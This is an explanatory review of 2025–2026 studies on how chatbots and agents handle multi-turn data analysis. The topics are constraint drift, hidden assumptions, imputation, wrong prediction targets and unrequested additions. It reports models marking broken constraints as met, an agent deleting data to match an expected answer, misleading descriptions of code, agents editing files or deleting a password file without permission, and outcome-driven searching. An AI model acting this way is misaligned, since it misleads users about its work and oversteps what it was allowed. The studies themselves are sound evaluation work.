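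Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested recall and obedience separately. The task was to design a piece of research from a written brief. There were 38 briefs from 24 fields, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a minimum sample size, and a few forbidden moves. Seven models wrote proposals under four conditions, for 2,116 usable runs:

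- a single request;
- six turns in which the user mostly wrote "Continue.";
- six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component";
- the same pressure with two pauses to reflect on the brief.

After each of the first five turns in a conversation, the model was asked to repeat the constraints word for word in a separate copy, so its answers never entered the main conversation. The brief was still in the conversation, so this tested whether the model could find and repeat the constraints, not whether it could remember them without help.

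The models repeated the constraints almost perfectly. Average accuracy on the last such test was 97.3%, and most of the shortfall came from a length limit that cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The study's main measure, the "knows-but-violates" rate, is the share of pressure runs in which the model could repeat the constraints but its final proposal did not fully respect them. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the proposals.

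| Model | Rate with Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The gap between the judges makes the individual percentages hard to rely on. The measure is also strict, since one "stretched" constraint is enough to count. With Opus as judge, about nine in ten positive cases were stretches rather than clear violations. The increase under pressure is better established. Human raters, who did not know the model or condition, found a clear violation in 2 of 26 single-request proposals and 15 of 41 proposals made under pressure.

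Extra turns alone did not have this effect. In the study's original scoring, which used Opus to score every model except Claude Sonnet, 33% of single-request proposals did not fully comply. The figure was 31% when the user only wrote "Continue." and 53% under pressure.

The prompts asked each model to end with a checklist stating whether it had met each constraint. In the two pressure conditions, a judge found 282 broken or stretched constraints across the five commercial models. The models included 229 of these in their final checklists but marked none of them as unmet.

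In one run, the brief for a study of measles outbreaks excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, a filter much like those in data analysis. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 instead in its first proposal and kept that figure to the end, with a "Yes" beside it in the checklist. When asked after turn 5 to reproduce the constraints, however, it gave 10,000.

The finding that models can recall a constraint and still violate it probably applies to data analysis better than the violation rates do. Kruthof studied prose proposals, with no dataset or code. Requests to add components conflict directly with a brief that limits them, whereas a request for another chart does not conflict with an age filter. Models also followed the constraints closest to data analysis fairly well. Across all conditions, they failed 5.3% of checks on minimum sample sizes and 3.8% of checks on required methods,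 compared with 19.8% for limits on resources such as budgets.

A small follow-up with 10 programming briefs and three models is another reason for caution. The rates under pressure looked similar to those for research proposals, but Flash-Lite had already fallen short in 19 of 20 single requests, so pressure could not explain its failures. Kruthof does not claim that the finding extends to code. However, the study used research proposals partly because no automatic test reveals a broken constraint in them, and usually none reveals a missing filter either.

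### Forgetting without contradiction

Checking a list of everything agreed so far for conflicts is a natural safeguard, but *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) shows that it misses some failures. The study used 816 logic, scheduling and seating puzzles that add one to three constraints at each of four to ten turns. Software extracted the constraints into a list. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be met at once, checked the list and the model's answer separately.

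If L is the ledger and A is the answer, the two kinds of failure are:

contradiction: no answer can satisfy L

satisfiable drift: some answer can satisfy L, but A does not

Satisfiable drift occurs when an answer breaks a requirement in the ledger even though all the requirements can be met together, such as when the ledger rules out Tuesday for Bob and the answer puts him there. A ledger that requires Bob to be both on Tuesday and not on Tuesday is a contradiction instead.

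Kawada compared four methods on four openly downloadable models. The model answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, received the ledger in its prompt, or received the ledger and up to two chances to repair a faulty answer. For a contradiction, the repair message included a minimal set of conflicting constraints. For drift, it reported a conflict but did not identify the broken constraint.

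| Model | Accuracy, best method without repair | Accuracy with repair | Errors left after repair | Of these, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 3,970 | 3,970 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 3,504 | 3,438 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 1,775 | 1,774 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 2,117 | 2,115 |

Repair helped every model, but 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were drift. Even with repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. Supplying the ledger without repair gave mixed results, and two models did slightly worse than when they answered directly.

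The proportion of drift is less surprising given that every puzzle had a solution at every turn, so a contradiction could arise only if something false entered the ledger, for instance through a misread constraint. Kawada calls the remaining errors forgetting, but in the repair runs the model had the ledger in its prompt. Many of the errors may have occurred because the puzzles were hard. With repair, gpt-oss-120b solved 87% of scheduling turns but only 36% of seating turns, which involve six to eight people and rules about who sits next to whom. Applying an age filter is far easier. The study also did not test commercial models or data analysis.

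The same distinction applies to the hospital analysis. "Adults only", "within 30 days" and "adjust for severity" are compatible with one another, so a consistency check passes at turn 9 just as it did at turn 2. The check compares the requirements with each other, not with the rows the code used. In one respect, a data analysis is harder to check than a puzzle. An answer that puts Bob on Tuesday visibly breaks the rule, but a reader can't tell from a readmission rate of 26.7% whether it covers only adults.

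For the same reason, asking the chatbot to repeat the requirements does not show that its code applies them. If the user asks at turn 9 which patients the analysis covers, the chatbot can correctly repeat "adults only" from turn 2, even though the rate came from the unfiltered `df` of 1,200 patients. The answer may even make the user more confident in the wrong rate.

The conversation may never mention that a requirement was dropped. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026), a benchmark for search systems, gives the example of an auditor looking for chats in which a model receives a formatting rule, breaks it several turns later and never corrects itself. The failure is evident to someone who reads the whole transcript, but if the participants never discuss it, a search has few words to match.

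To find out whether the filter still applies, the user has to check the computation. The turn-9 script never restricts age between loading the file and calculating the rate. A user who cannot read code can ask for the number of rows behind the result, provided the chatbot runs code to count them. Here the count would be 1,200, but the user knows from turn 2 that there are 1,000 adults. Runtime checks on filters and joins can automate this comparison.

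## How do assumptions change without the user being told?

Even when a chatbot uses the right rows, variables and method, the result depends on choices that few users specify. A user might ask for a readmission rate without saying how to handle blank cells, but the code has to handle them somehow. The chatbot often makes such choices itself as it writes the code, and the user may never learn what they were.

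### Choices that every analysis must settle

In the hospital example, each of these assumptions could reasonably go either way.

| Assumption | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Leave out patients whose severity is blank | Estimate their severity from other columns |
| Outliers | Keep a recorded stay of 400 days | Delete it as a typing error |
| Outcome | A return for any reason | A return for the same illness |
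| Population | Every adult who went home | Only adults living nearby, since others may return to a different hospital |
| Time window | The past 12 months | Every year in the file |
| Reference category | Compare phoned patients with the rest | Compare the rest with phoned patients |

The reference category is the group that a regression compares the others with. Changing it doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it changes the numbers the user reads. The odds ratio for the call is 0.44 when the reference is patients who weren't phoned, and about 2.3 (1 divided by 0.44) when the reference is patients who were. Both describe the same pattern, but a reader who misses the switch will think the call is harmful. Statistical software often uses the category that comes first alphabetically as the reference. If the chatbot relabels a severity column from "mild", "moderate" and "severe" to "low",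 "medium" and "high", the reference changes from "mild" to "high".

Outcomes are harder to settle because the file rarely defines them. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) examines words such as "unusual", "high-risk" and "rate". Agents turned these words into code that ran but did not capture what the user meant. A human analyst can draw on company policy and knowledge of how the organisation works, whereas an agent often has only the column names, the values and a little documentation.

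Even calculating a "rate" requires deciding what to divide by. Suppose the 310 readmitted adults were readmitted 400 times in total, so the 1,000 patients had 1,400 stays. The readmission rate is then 31% of patients (310/1,000) or 29% of stays (400/1,400).

### Filling a gap or overriding a choice

A chatbot fills a gap when it makes a choice that is still open, but it overrides a choice when it departs from what the conversation or the file has already settled. For example, a chatbot that estimates patients' blank severity values at turn 6 overrides the user's request at turn 2 to leave those patients out, even if the estimates are good.

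Whether an assumption becomes part of the specification also depends on whether the user has seen it. For example, a chatbot might leave out 40 patients with no recorded severity. If it reports this and the user carries on, the user has more or less agreed to the rule. But if the chatbot never mentions the rule, it can reverse it several turns later without contradicting anything in the conversation, even though its earlier and later results are no longer comparable. The chatbot may also build on an early guess in later turns, or keep an assumption that the user meant to try only once.

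### How filling in averages creates false precision

Some ways of filling in missing values make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose 200 patients were due to complete a recovery questionnaire, but only 100 did. Their scores have a mean of 51.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The user asks the chatbot to "deal with the missing values", and it fills all 100 blanks with 51.5.

The standard error of a mean measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. With the observed scores only, it is

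10 / √100 = 1.0.

The standard deviation depends on the squared distances of the values from the mean. For the 100 real scores, these add up to 99 × 10² = 9,900. The filled-in scores sit exactly on the mean, so they add nothing to the total, but the formula now divides it by 199 instead of 99. The standard deviation drops to √(9,900 / 199) = 7.05, and the standard error becomes

7.05 / √200 = 0.50.

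The standard error has halved although nobody collected more information. The mean is still 51.5, so a user who compares the averages before and after will see no change. But if the national average is 50, the hospital's lead over it has grown from 1.5 standard errors to 3. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the hospital's true mean were 50, falls from 0.14 to 0.003.

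More generally, this method multiplies the standard error by roughly the share of values that are observed, so with 20% missing, the standard error is about 0.8 times what it should be. The method also shrinks correlations. If half of one column is missing at random, a true correlation of 0.6 with another column falls to about 0.42.

Leaving out the blanks keeps the standard error at 1.0, though the mean may still be wrong if the sickest patients were the least likely to answer. Multiple imputation fills each blank several times with different plausible values and counts the spread between the versions as extra uncertainty. A chatbot could defend either method, but the user needs to know which one it chose.

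### Questions with a missing definition

The questions in ConDABench, a benchmark by Dutta and colleagues, come from 338 published articles, mostly from a weekly community project called TidyTuesday. Such articles rarely explain every choice behind a result, so questions drawn from them can be underspecified without being deliberately written that way. The expected answer to the question about low-budget horror films is a correlation of −0.1259, but neither the question nor the article gives the cutoff for "low-budget".

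To recover the missing choices, one AI agent wrote code for each question without seeing the answer. A second agent compared the output with the published answer and gave hints that were not supposed to reveal it. They repeated this until the code reproduced the published answer, in this case with a cutoff of $1 million. Of 2,398 candidate questions, 1,420 were kept.

Code can reproduce an article's answer without following the same analytical choices. One question was which country had the highest death rate from indoor air pollution in 1990. The expected answer was Afghanistan, but the Solomon Islands had the highest rate in the data, so the agent deleted them. Dutta and colleagues present this as a flaw in their benchmark, but it is also a clear example of an AI system excluding data to reach an expected result. Such cases seem uncommon, since human experts who checked 275 of the tasks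 found that about 93% needed no correction.

The study sorts failures into eight categories, three of which concern assumptions directly:

- Misread context, as when the user asks about the growth of product A and the model calculates it for product B, which the conversation mentioned in passing.
- Poor handling of ambiguity, as when "growth rate" could refer to revenue or customers and the model picks one without saying so.
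- Inconsistency over time, as when "Q2" means the second quarter of 2022 at first and of 2023 later in the chat.

The other categories are faulty reasoning, ignored instructions, processing errors, vague answers and invented facts. A chatbot overrides what the user said when it misreads the product, but supplies a value the user didn't give when it picks a growth rate.

The study used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate whether the assistant had ignored a direct instruction or done something unintended at any point in a conversation, a category broader than misread context. The rate was 27% to 61% of conversations, depending on the model and the software that ran it. For o3, the most accurate model in the test, it was 31%. In one example, the assistant analysed a different column from the one the user had suggested.

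Some assistants rarely asked what the user meant; OpenAI's o3 asked for clarification in only 3% of conversations. It still answered 81% of the questions correctly, but only 54% of the 103 questions whose code had taken the most attempts to recover. Asking more often did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 57% of conversations and scored 69% when it ran through OpenAI's Assistants API, while with a simpler code tool it asked in 8% and scored 71%. An assistant may ask about something unimportant and still guess a cutoff.

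All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The conversations were also very short, averaging 1.08 exchanges for o3, so the benchmark mostly measures how assistants fill gaps at the start, not whether they stick to their choices later.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

The column a user names may not quite be the outcome they need, and this gap can be more serious than a missing cutoff. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested current models on this problem in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

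In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report about a child, which leads to an investigation and possibly family services. The data record whether someone reported the child again within six months. The workers want to identify children who would be at high risk without help, but many children in the data received help.

In a hypothetical group of 100 children with identical records, workers screened in 80, of whom 8 (10%) were reported again. They screened out the other 20, of whom 6 (30%) were reported again. A model trained on all 100 predicts a 14% risk for the next such child. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without services is 30%, and the model's prediction is lower only because most of the earlier children received services.

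X is the child's record, Y is the recorded outcome, T is 1 for children who were screened in and 0 for the rest, Y(0) is the outcome a child would have without intervention, and E is the expected value.

The target: E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

A model trained on everyone: E[Y | X]

The equality in the first line holds only under the assumption that, among children with the same record, the screening decision is unrelated to how they would have fared without help. Every kind of child must also have had some chance of being screened out, or there would be no screened-out cases of that kind to learn from.

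The simplest solution is to train only on children who were screened out. Zhang and Coston also accepted code that included the screening decision as a variable and set it to "screened out" for every prediction, and code that reweighted the screened-out cases to represent everyone. The other two tasks, which have the same structure, are to predict patients' healthcare costs without a care-management programme and jobseekers' earnings without a training course.

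Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. In August 2026, they tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. In late September, they added the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each request was a single message that described the task and the columns, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. Seven versions of the message gave different amounts of guidance, and each model received every version 30 times per dataset.

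Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the code would estimate the intended outcome, but nobody ran the code. One of the researchers checked responses from the newer models and agreed with Claude on this point in 104 of 105 cases.

The table shows how often the code estimated the intended outcome in child welfare (CW), healthcare (H) and employment (E).

| Guidance in the message | Older: CW | Older: H | Older: E | Newer: CW | Newer: H | Newer: E |
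|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0% | 0% | 20% | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How the decision affects outcomes and how people will use the predictions | 51% | 57% | 51% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56% | 67% | 79% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| The same, with the target fully defined | 68% | 72% | 78% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Target in mathematical notation, with the main assumption | 93% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
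| Instruction to train only on cases without the intervention | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Notation, assumption and instruction together | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models were able to apply the technique when the user plainly described how screening affects outcomes, even if the description left the target implicit. Without that description they usually didn't apply it, and a user who doesn't know that the effect of screening matters is unlikely to mention it.

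The averages for the older models combine very different results. With the plain description in child welfare, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 each succeeded in 29 or 30 of 30 attempts, while Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in two and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano in none. The newer models also differed without a hint. Opus 5.5 estimated the right outcome in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses, Fable 5.1 in 7, and GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 in none.

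Zhang and Coston suspect that models did best on employment because the data come from a job-training study well known in research on cause and effect, although they had altered the data to make it harder to recognise. Their search for source names in the responses complicates this explanation. The newer models did far better on employment than on healthcare, but they named the original source or related work in under 2% of employment responses, compared with 26% of healthcare responses. However, models may recognise a dataset without naming it.

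Whether these responses count as departures depends on what the user's message said. In the version with no hint, the user asked for a model of repeat reports to "inform future screening decisions". Code trained on every child predicts the column the user named, so it fills a gap in the request badly but doesn't override anything the user said. In the fourth version, the user defined high risk as the risk of another report if the child is screened out. The older models' code still overrode that definition by estimating something else in about a third of child-welfare responses.

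### When the explanation and the code disagree

Many responses acknowledged that past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes but did not adequately address this in the code. Without a hint, the newer models showed this pattern in 57% of child-welfare responses (86 of 150), 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. Some of these responses also warned the user that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention.

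| Newer models, no hint | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code estimated the intended outcome | 34 | 3 | 117 |
| Code did not, but the response explicitly warned of this | 63 | 25 | 21 |
| Code did not, and the response only acknowledged the problem | 23 | 35 | 0 |
| Code did not, and the response did not acknowledge the problem | 30 | 87 | 12 |
| Total responses | 150 | 150 | 150 |

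About two-thirds of the mismatches therefore came with a clear warning. In one employment response, the chatbot told the user that its model "does not estimate earnings without training". The user can then ask for a different model, but anyone who copies the code without reading the explanation will still get the wrong predictions.

The 87 healthcare responses that neither solved nor acknowledged the problem gave the user no sign of it. The harm may be smaller in these cases, because only about 0.9% of the patients in the data were in the care programme, too few to change the overall average much. Predictions for very ill patients could still be wrong if the programme mostly enrolled such patients.

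False claims were rarer than omissions. Zhang and Coston counted a response as misleading if it stated without qualification that it estimated the intended outcome when its code did not, or if its explanation misdescribed the code. Among the older models, 3.8% of responses were misleading with no hint and 8.1% with the three plain-language descriptions. Sonnet 4.6 produced half of the 131 misleading responses to those descriptions. The rate may have risen because the descriptions gave the models wording to repeat in a false claim. For the newer models, the rates were 1.1% with no hint and 0.15% with the descriptions.

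Even when the code followed the right procedure, the response often left out the assumptions that the procedure needs. When the message simply told models to train on cases without the intervention, 2.4% of the older models' correct responses and 21% of the newer models' included any of these assumptions. The models were not overriding the user, who had chosen the procedure. But a user who had copied the instruction from a colleague would not learn from such a response when the procedure stops working.

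When a model is asked whether it has handled the problem, its answer can change with how the question is asked. In a follow-up with the six older models, Zhang and Coston asked about the same code in two ways. They asked for the model's confidence that it had avoided the distortion, as a percentage in one question and as a choice of phrases such as "somewhat confident" in the other. Both questions also let the model answer that its approach did not try to avoid the distortion. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model gave that answer to the percentage question but chose a confidence phrase in the other.

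These were all single requests, so they cannot show drift over a conversation. A real user could also have replied to a warning and asked for a correction.

### How far reasonable choices can move a result

The child-welfare task had one right answer, but many choices in data analysis have several. Experiments in 2026 found a great deal of variety in how chatbots make such choices. Earlier, the worry had been that they would be too predictable. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica described a concern about "lowest common denominator" analyses, in which a user pastes in some data and the model runs whatever is most popular.

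In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, agents running on two Claude and two Qwen models were told exactly what quantity to estimate but chose the rest of the method themselves. Another AI system audited 4,946 runs on three datasets and rejected those with invented results or serious errors in method; 67% passed. One hypothesis was that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Even the runs that passed the audit disagreed on the direction of this effect, with some estimates positive and others negative.

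The instructions also affected the conclusions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was probably false, while others were told to find the strongest possible support for it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two groups, depending on the dataset. The audit narrowed this gap but did not close it. Few users would give such blunt instructions, and calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

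Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can matter more when an agent tries many analyses. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph of opinion, such as a favourable or unfavourable view of immigration, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents given opposite opinions got almost the same results in the first round. The gap between them widened in later rounds and grew again when they chose which result to report. The final gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views who had studied the same data.

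An agent assigned anti-immigration views recorded in its notes that its first results showed a consistent negative effect. An agent assigned pro-immigration views got similar first results, but noted that differences between countries might be distorting the estimate and decided to adjust for them. The adjustment was reasonable, but the agent chose it after seeing a result that conflicted with its assigned opinion.

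To map the possible results, Miao and colleagues added agents with no stated opinion and collected 4,392 analyses that passed an AI review. Of these, 71% showed a negative effect and most of the rest showed a positive one. The definition of immigration had a particularly large influence, and a user who asks about "immigration" has not specified one. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to show a negative effect, while those that used new arrivals tended to show a positive one.

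The central 95% of the estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the data but not for the analyst's choices, so a user who sees only one result and its interval can't tell that the estimates vary this much.

"Defensible" is a fairly loose standard here. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40 final reports from the study's four research questions. For 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error, but reviewers often disagreed. Each agent was also told to try 100 models, which probably produced more variety than an ordinary request would.

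The same variety could appear between turns of a conversation. A chatbot that writes a fresh script for each question may count existing immigrants at turn 3 and new arrivals at turn 8. Each result could pass a review, but the difference between them would come from the change in definition, not from anything the user wanted to compare. Neither study tested this directly.

Writing the choices down can reduce the variation. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* also gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents could depart from the method where they thought it necessary and had to make any choices the team had not documented. Their estimates clustered around the team's original result.

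## Why do chatbots add analyses nobody requested, and what harm do they do?

A chatbot can do everything the user asked and then add analyses the user didn't request. Users often like the extra work, and some of it is useful. The harm depends mostly on whether the addition appears alongside the requested result, changes the data used to produce that result, or takes the place of the user's next instruction.

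### Three kinds of addition

Extra output is anything the chatbot produces in addition to the requested result. If the hospital asks for its regression and also receives a chart of readmissions by weekday, the odds ratio for the phone call is still 0.44, and the user can ignore the chart.

An unrequested data change alters the rows or values that the results depend on. Suppose the hospital asks for the average length of stay of ten patients, who stayed 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 28 days. The average is 6.0 days. If the chatbot first removes outliers with a common rule of thumb, it deletes the 28-day stay and reports 3.6 days. That stay was real and took up almost half of the 60 bed-days, so a hospital that planned its beds around the lower figure would have too few.

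A chatbot runs ahead when it gives a final answer before the user has given the next instruction. For example, a user may ask to see the columns first, planning to decide afterwards which data to exclude. The chatbot makes that decision itself, fits a model and writes a conclusion in one reply.

### Pressing ahead and over-asking in IDA-Bench

The most direct evidence on unrequested analyses comes from *IDA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark by Li, Liu and colleagues in which a simulated user guides an analysis one step at a time. The researchers narrowed 15,108 recent notebooks from Kaggle, a website where people share data analyses, down to 25 prediction tasks. From each notebook they extracted six to ten "reference insights", which are choices the original analyst had made. One insight for a weather dataset was to flag columns with many missing values instead of dropping them.

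Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the user and had access to these insights. It was instructed to begin with general requests and to give details only when the agent asked for guidance or contradicted an insight. An agent that rushed to finish could therefore miss some insights. The simulated user read the agent's summaries but not its code. A conversation could last up to 30 rounds. A run succeeded if the agent's final predictions were at least as good as those from the original notebook.

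| Model | Runs with a valid submission | Runs that matched the human result | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 40% | 18.2 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 96% | 40% | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 40% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 24% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 12% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12% | 4% | 9.7 |

All the agents had the same instructions not to go beyond the requested analysis and to get the user's confirmation before making any consequential change to the dataset. Claude 3.7 often went ahead anyway. In a task on identifying who wrote short texts, the user suggested a technique that condenses many columns into a few. Claude called the suggestion excellent and tried it with 300 condensed columns, whereas the reference solution used 20. After a poor result, it went back to its earlier model, declared the technique ineffective and finished before the user could correct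 the number of columns.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem. In a sales-forecasting task, it listed 12 steps and asked for permission to proceed. When the user said yes, it set out much the same plan in 16 steps and asked again. The conversation eventually reached its limit on rounds.

Both models matched the human result in 10 of the 25 tasks, so neither habit was clearly better for the final score. The score is also a poor measure of how often the agents added unrequested analysis, because a run with a lot of it could still succeed. Li and colleagues identified the two styles by reading transcripts, but the average number of turns also fits their description. The set-up may explain part of the behaviour. Every agent's instructions gave a file of predictions as the goal from the start, which could lead a model to produce one early, and the confirmation rule could have prompted Gemini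 to ask.

With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on about 25% of tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 5%.

### Newer models and unstated limits

All six models date from the first half of 2025, and their successors appear to have no published IDA-Bench scores. The closest recent evidence comes from software development. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue as the user. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 still edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the user asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek replied that the idea was fully feasible and that it had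 already implemented it.

Another language model counted these edits. A person checked ten of its verdicts and agreed with seven. The other three involved edits to comments or documentation, which the person did not consider important, so some of the counted edits were probably harmless.

Similarly, in data analysis, a user might ask whether the length-of-stay column has outliers and find that the chatbot has deleted them. Lim and Neo did not test this, but the same misreading of a question as an instruction could cause it. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, has suggested that the model's excessive initiative may come from training on long tasks.

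Users also rarely list the actions they do not want, so an agent has to infer the limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes an old-looking file that holds the only copy of some passwords. The paper's benchmark has 500 such scenarios, in which an agent could finish the task without overstepping. Most requests for data analysis do not state what the agent is authorised to do. When researchers removed such a statement from the benchmark, Claude Code's rate of overstepping rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers the benchmark.

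### The statistical cost of extra tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If a chatbot runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effects, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36,

so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.36, or 64%.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot fits the requested regression, then compares readmissions across 20 other columns and reports only that patients who went home on a Friday came back more often (p = 0.03). That result would be mildly interesting if it came from the only extra test. But a standard correction for 20 tests divides the 5% threshold by 20, which gives 0.0025, and the Friday p-value is well above that. Readers can't apply this correction unless they know how many tests the chatbot ran.

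The extra tests don't damage the regression if the chatbot would have reported it whatever it showed, but choosing what to report after seeing the results is a problem. Researchers call this p-hacking when people do it, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that a researcher can use a language model to rerun and revise an analysis immediately and repeatedly. An unrequested change to the data can have the same effect as an extra test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists outlier removal and subgroup analysis among the choices that can produce significant results where none should exist.

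Sometimes the user's question invites a search through many comparisons. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a behavioural dataset of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code ran all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons, then reported the strongest significant result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). It did say that it had searched every pair. If the dataset had ten columns, there would be 45 pairs. If the tests were independent and the data pure noise, the smallest p-value would be 0.019 or lower 58% of the time.

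In practice, tests on one dataset usually overlap, which makes the inflation smaller. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured the inflation from repeated attempts at one question. They took records from real databases and randomly assigned a made-up treatment that had no effect, so every significant result was a false positive. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. In each experiment, the model had ten rounds to change which background variables it adjusted for. It saw the estimated effect after each round, then reported whether the treatment worked.

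The models reported a false effect in 11.1% of experiments, compared with 7.5% for their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results. Ten independent tests would have produced a false effect in 40% of experiments. The increase was much smaller because all ten analyses estimated the same effect from the same outcomes and differed only in their adjustments. A chatbot that tests ten unrelated columns would come closer to 40%. The models had instructions to keep searching, so the experiment measures how much searching increases false findings, not how often chatbots search without being asked.

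### The cost to the conversation

Extra output can also make the requested result hard to find. If the hospital's odds ratio appears between five charts and a second model, the user has to work out which number answers the question. Finding it again several turns later is even harder because long transcripts are difficult to search.

Additions can make the next request ambiguous too. If the user writes "now do the same for women", "the same" could refer to the regression or to the weekday chart the chatbot added below it. A chatbot that repeats the chart has interpreted the request plausibly, even though the user never asked for the chart.

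Like a filter, a deletion carries into later turns if the chatbot saves the table. A regression at turn 6 would then leave out the patient with the 28-day stay. Patients with long stays are often the sickest, so the deletion could distort an analysis of severity even though the user had only wanted an average.

Li and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked DeepSeek-R1 to examine a dataset on electric vehicles, starting with its columns and basic statistics. DeepSeek-R1 treated this as a request to predict each vehicle's range and immediately submitted the median range as its prediction. It kept using medians for the rest of the conversation instead of building a model from the other columns. Models also settle on an answer too early in general conversation, but here the early answer was a saved file that looked like finished work.

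### When users welcome additions

People who analyse data often want more than a literal answer. For *LEXARA* (2026), Palani and Setlur interviewed 22 developers of chatbots that make charts and observed 16 professionals who use such tools. These users analysed a dataset with a commercial chatbot, then compared several language models' answers to the same questions.

Participants gave higher ratings to answers that pointed out trends and anomalies or suggested causes. One found it helpful that a model had mentioned a fall in fourth-quarter sales. Another wanted "rich actionable insights" rather than confirmation that the chatbot had followed instructions. Users who don't know what to look for can hardly request it, so banning all additions would make a chatbot less useful to the people who depend on it most.

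Participants also valued being told what a model had assumed. One accepted that a model might have to guess which column contained the date, but wanted it to name the column it had picked. They were less tolerant of unrequested changes to the data. One participant objected when a model filtered a chart to 2024 without being asked. Unlike an added remark about a fall in sales, a filter changes what the chart shows.

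Palani and Setlur's study was small. They recruited participants mainly at a visual analytics conference and did not measure whether the insights participants welcomed were correct. A participant who praises an interesting pattern may not know how many patterns the model examined before choosing it.

### Do people's preferences reward additions?

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on complete analysis reports. Users submitted their own data and question, received reports from two models without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the report they preferred. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

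The most common reason for a vote was that the report was "more complete", which appeared in 60.9% of votes with a reason. "More accurate" appeared in 48.5%. In a comparison on health spending, the winning report earned credit for going beyond a single regression across all countries by fitting separate models for each country and looking for nonlinear relationships.

Users also tended to prefer reports with more charts and tables. The researchers used a regression to control for the report's length, its running time and the model that wrote it. When one report had more charts than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of winning were 1.68 times as high. The ratio for tables was 1.58. Extra words and pages had no clear effect of their own.

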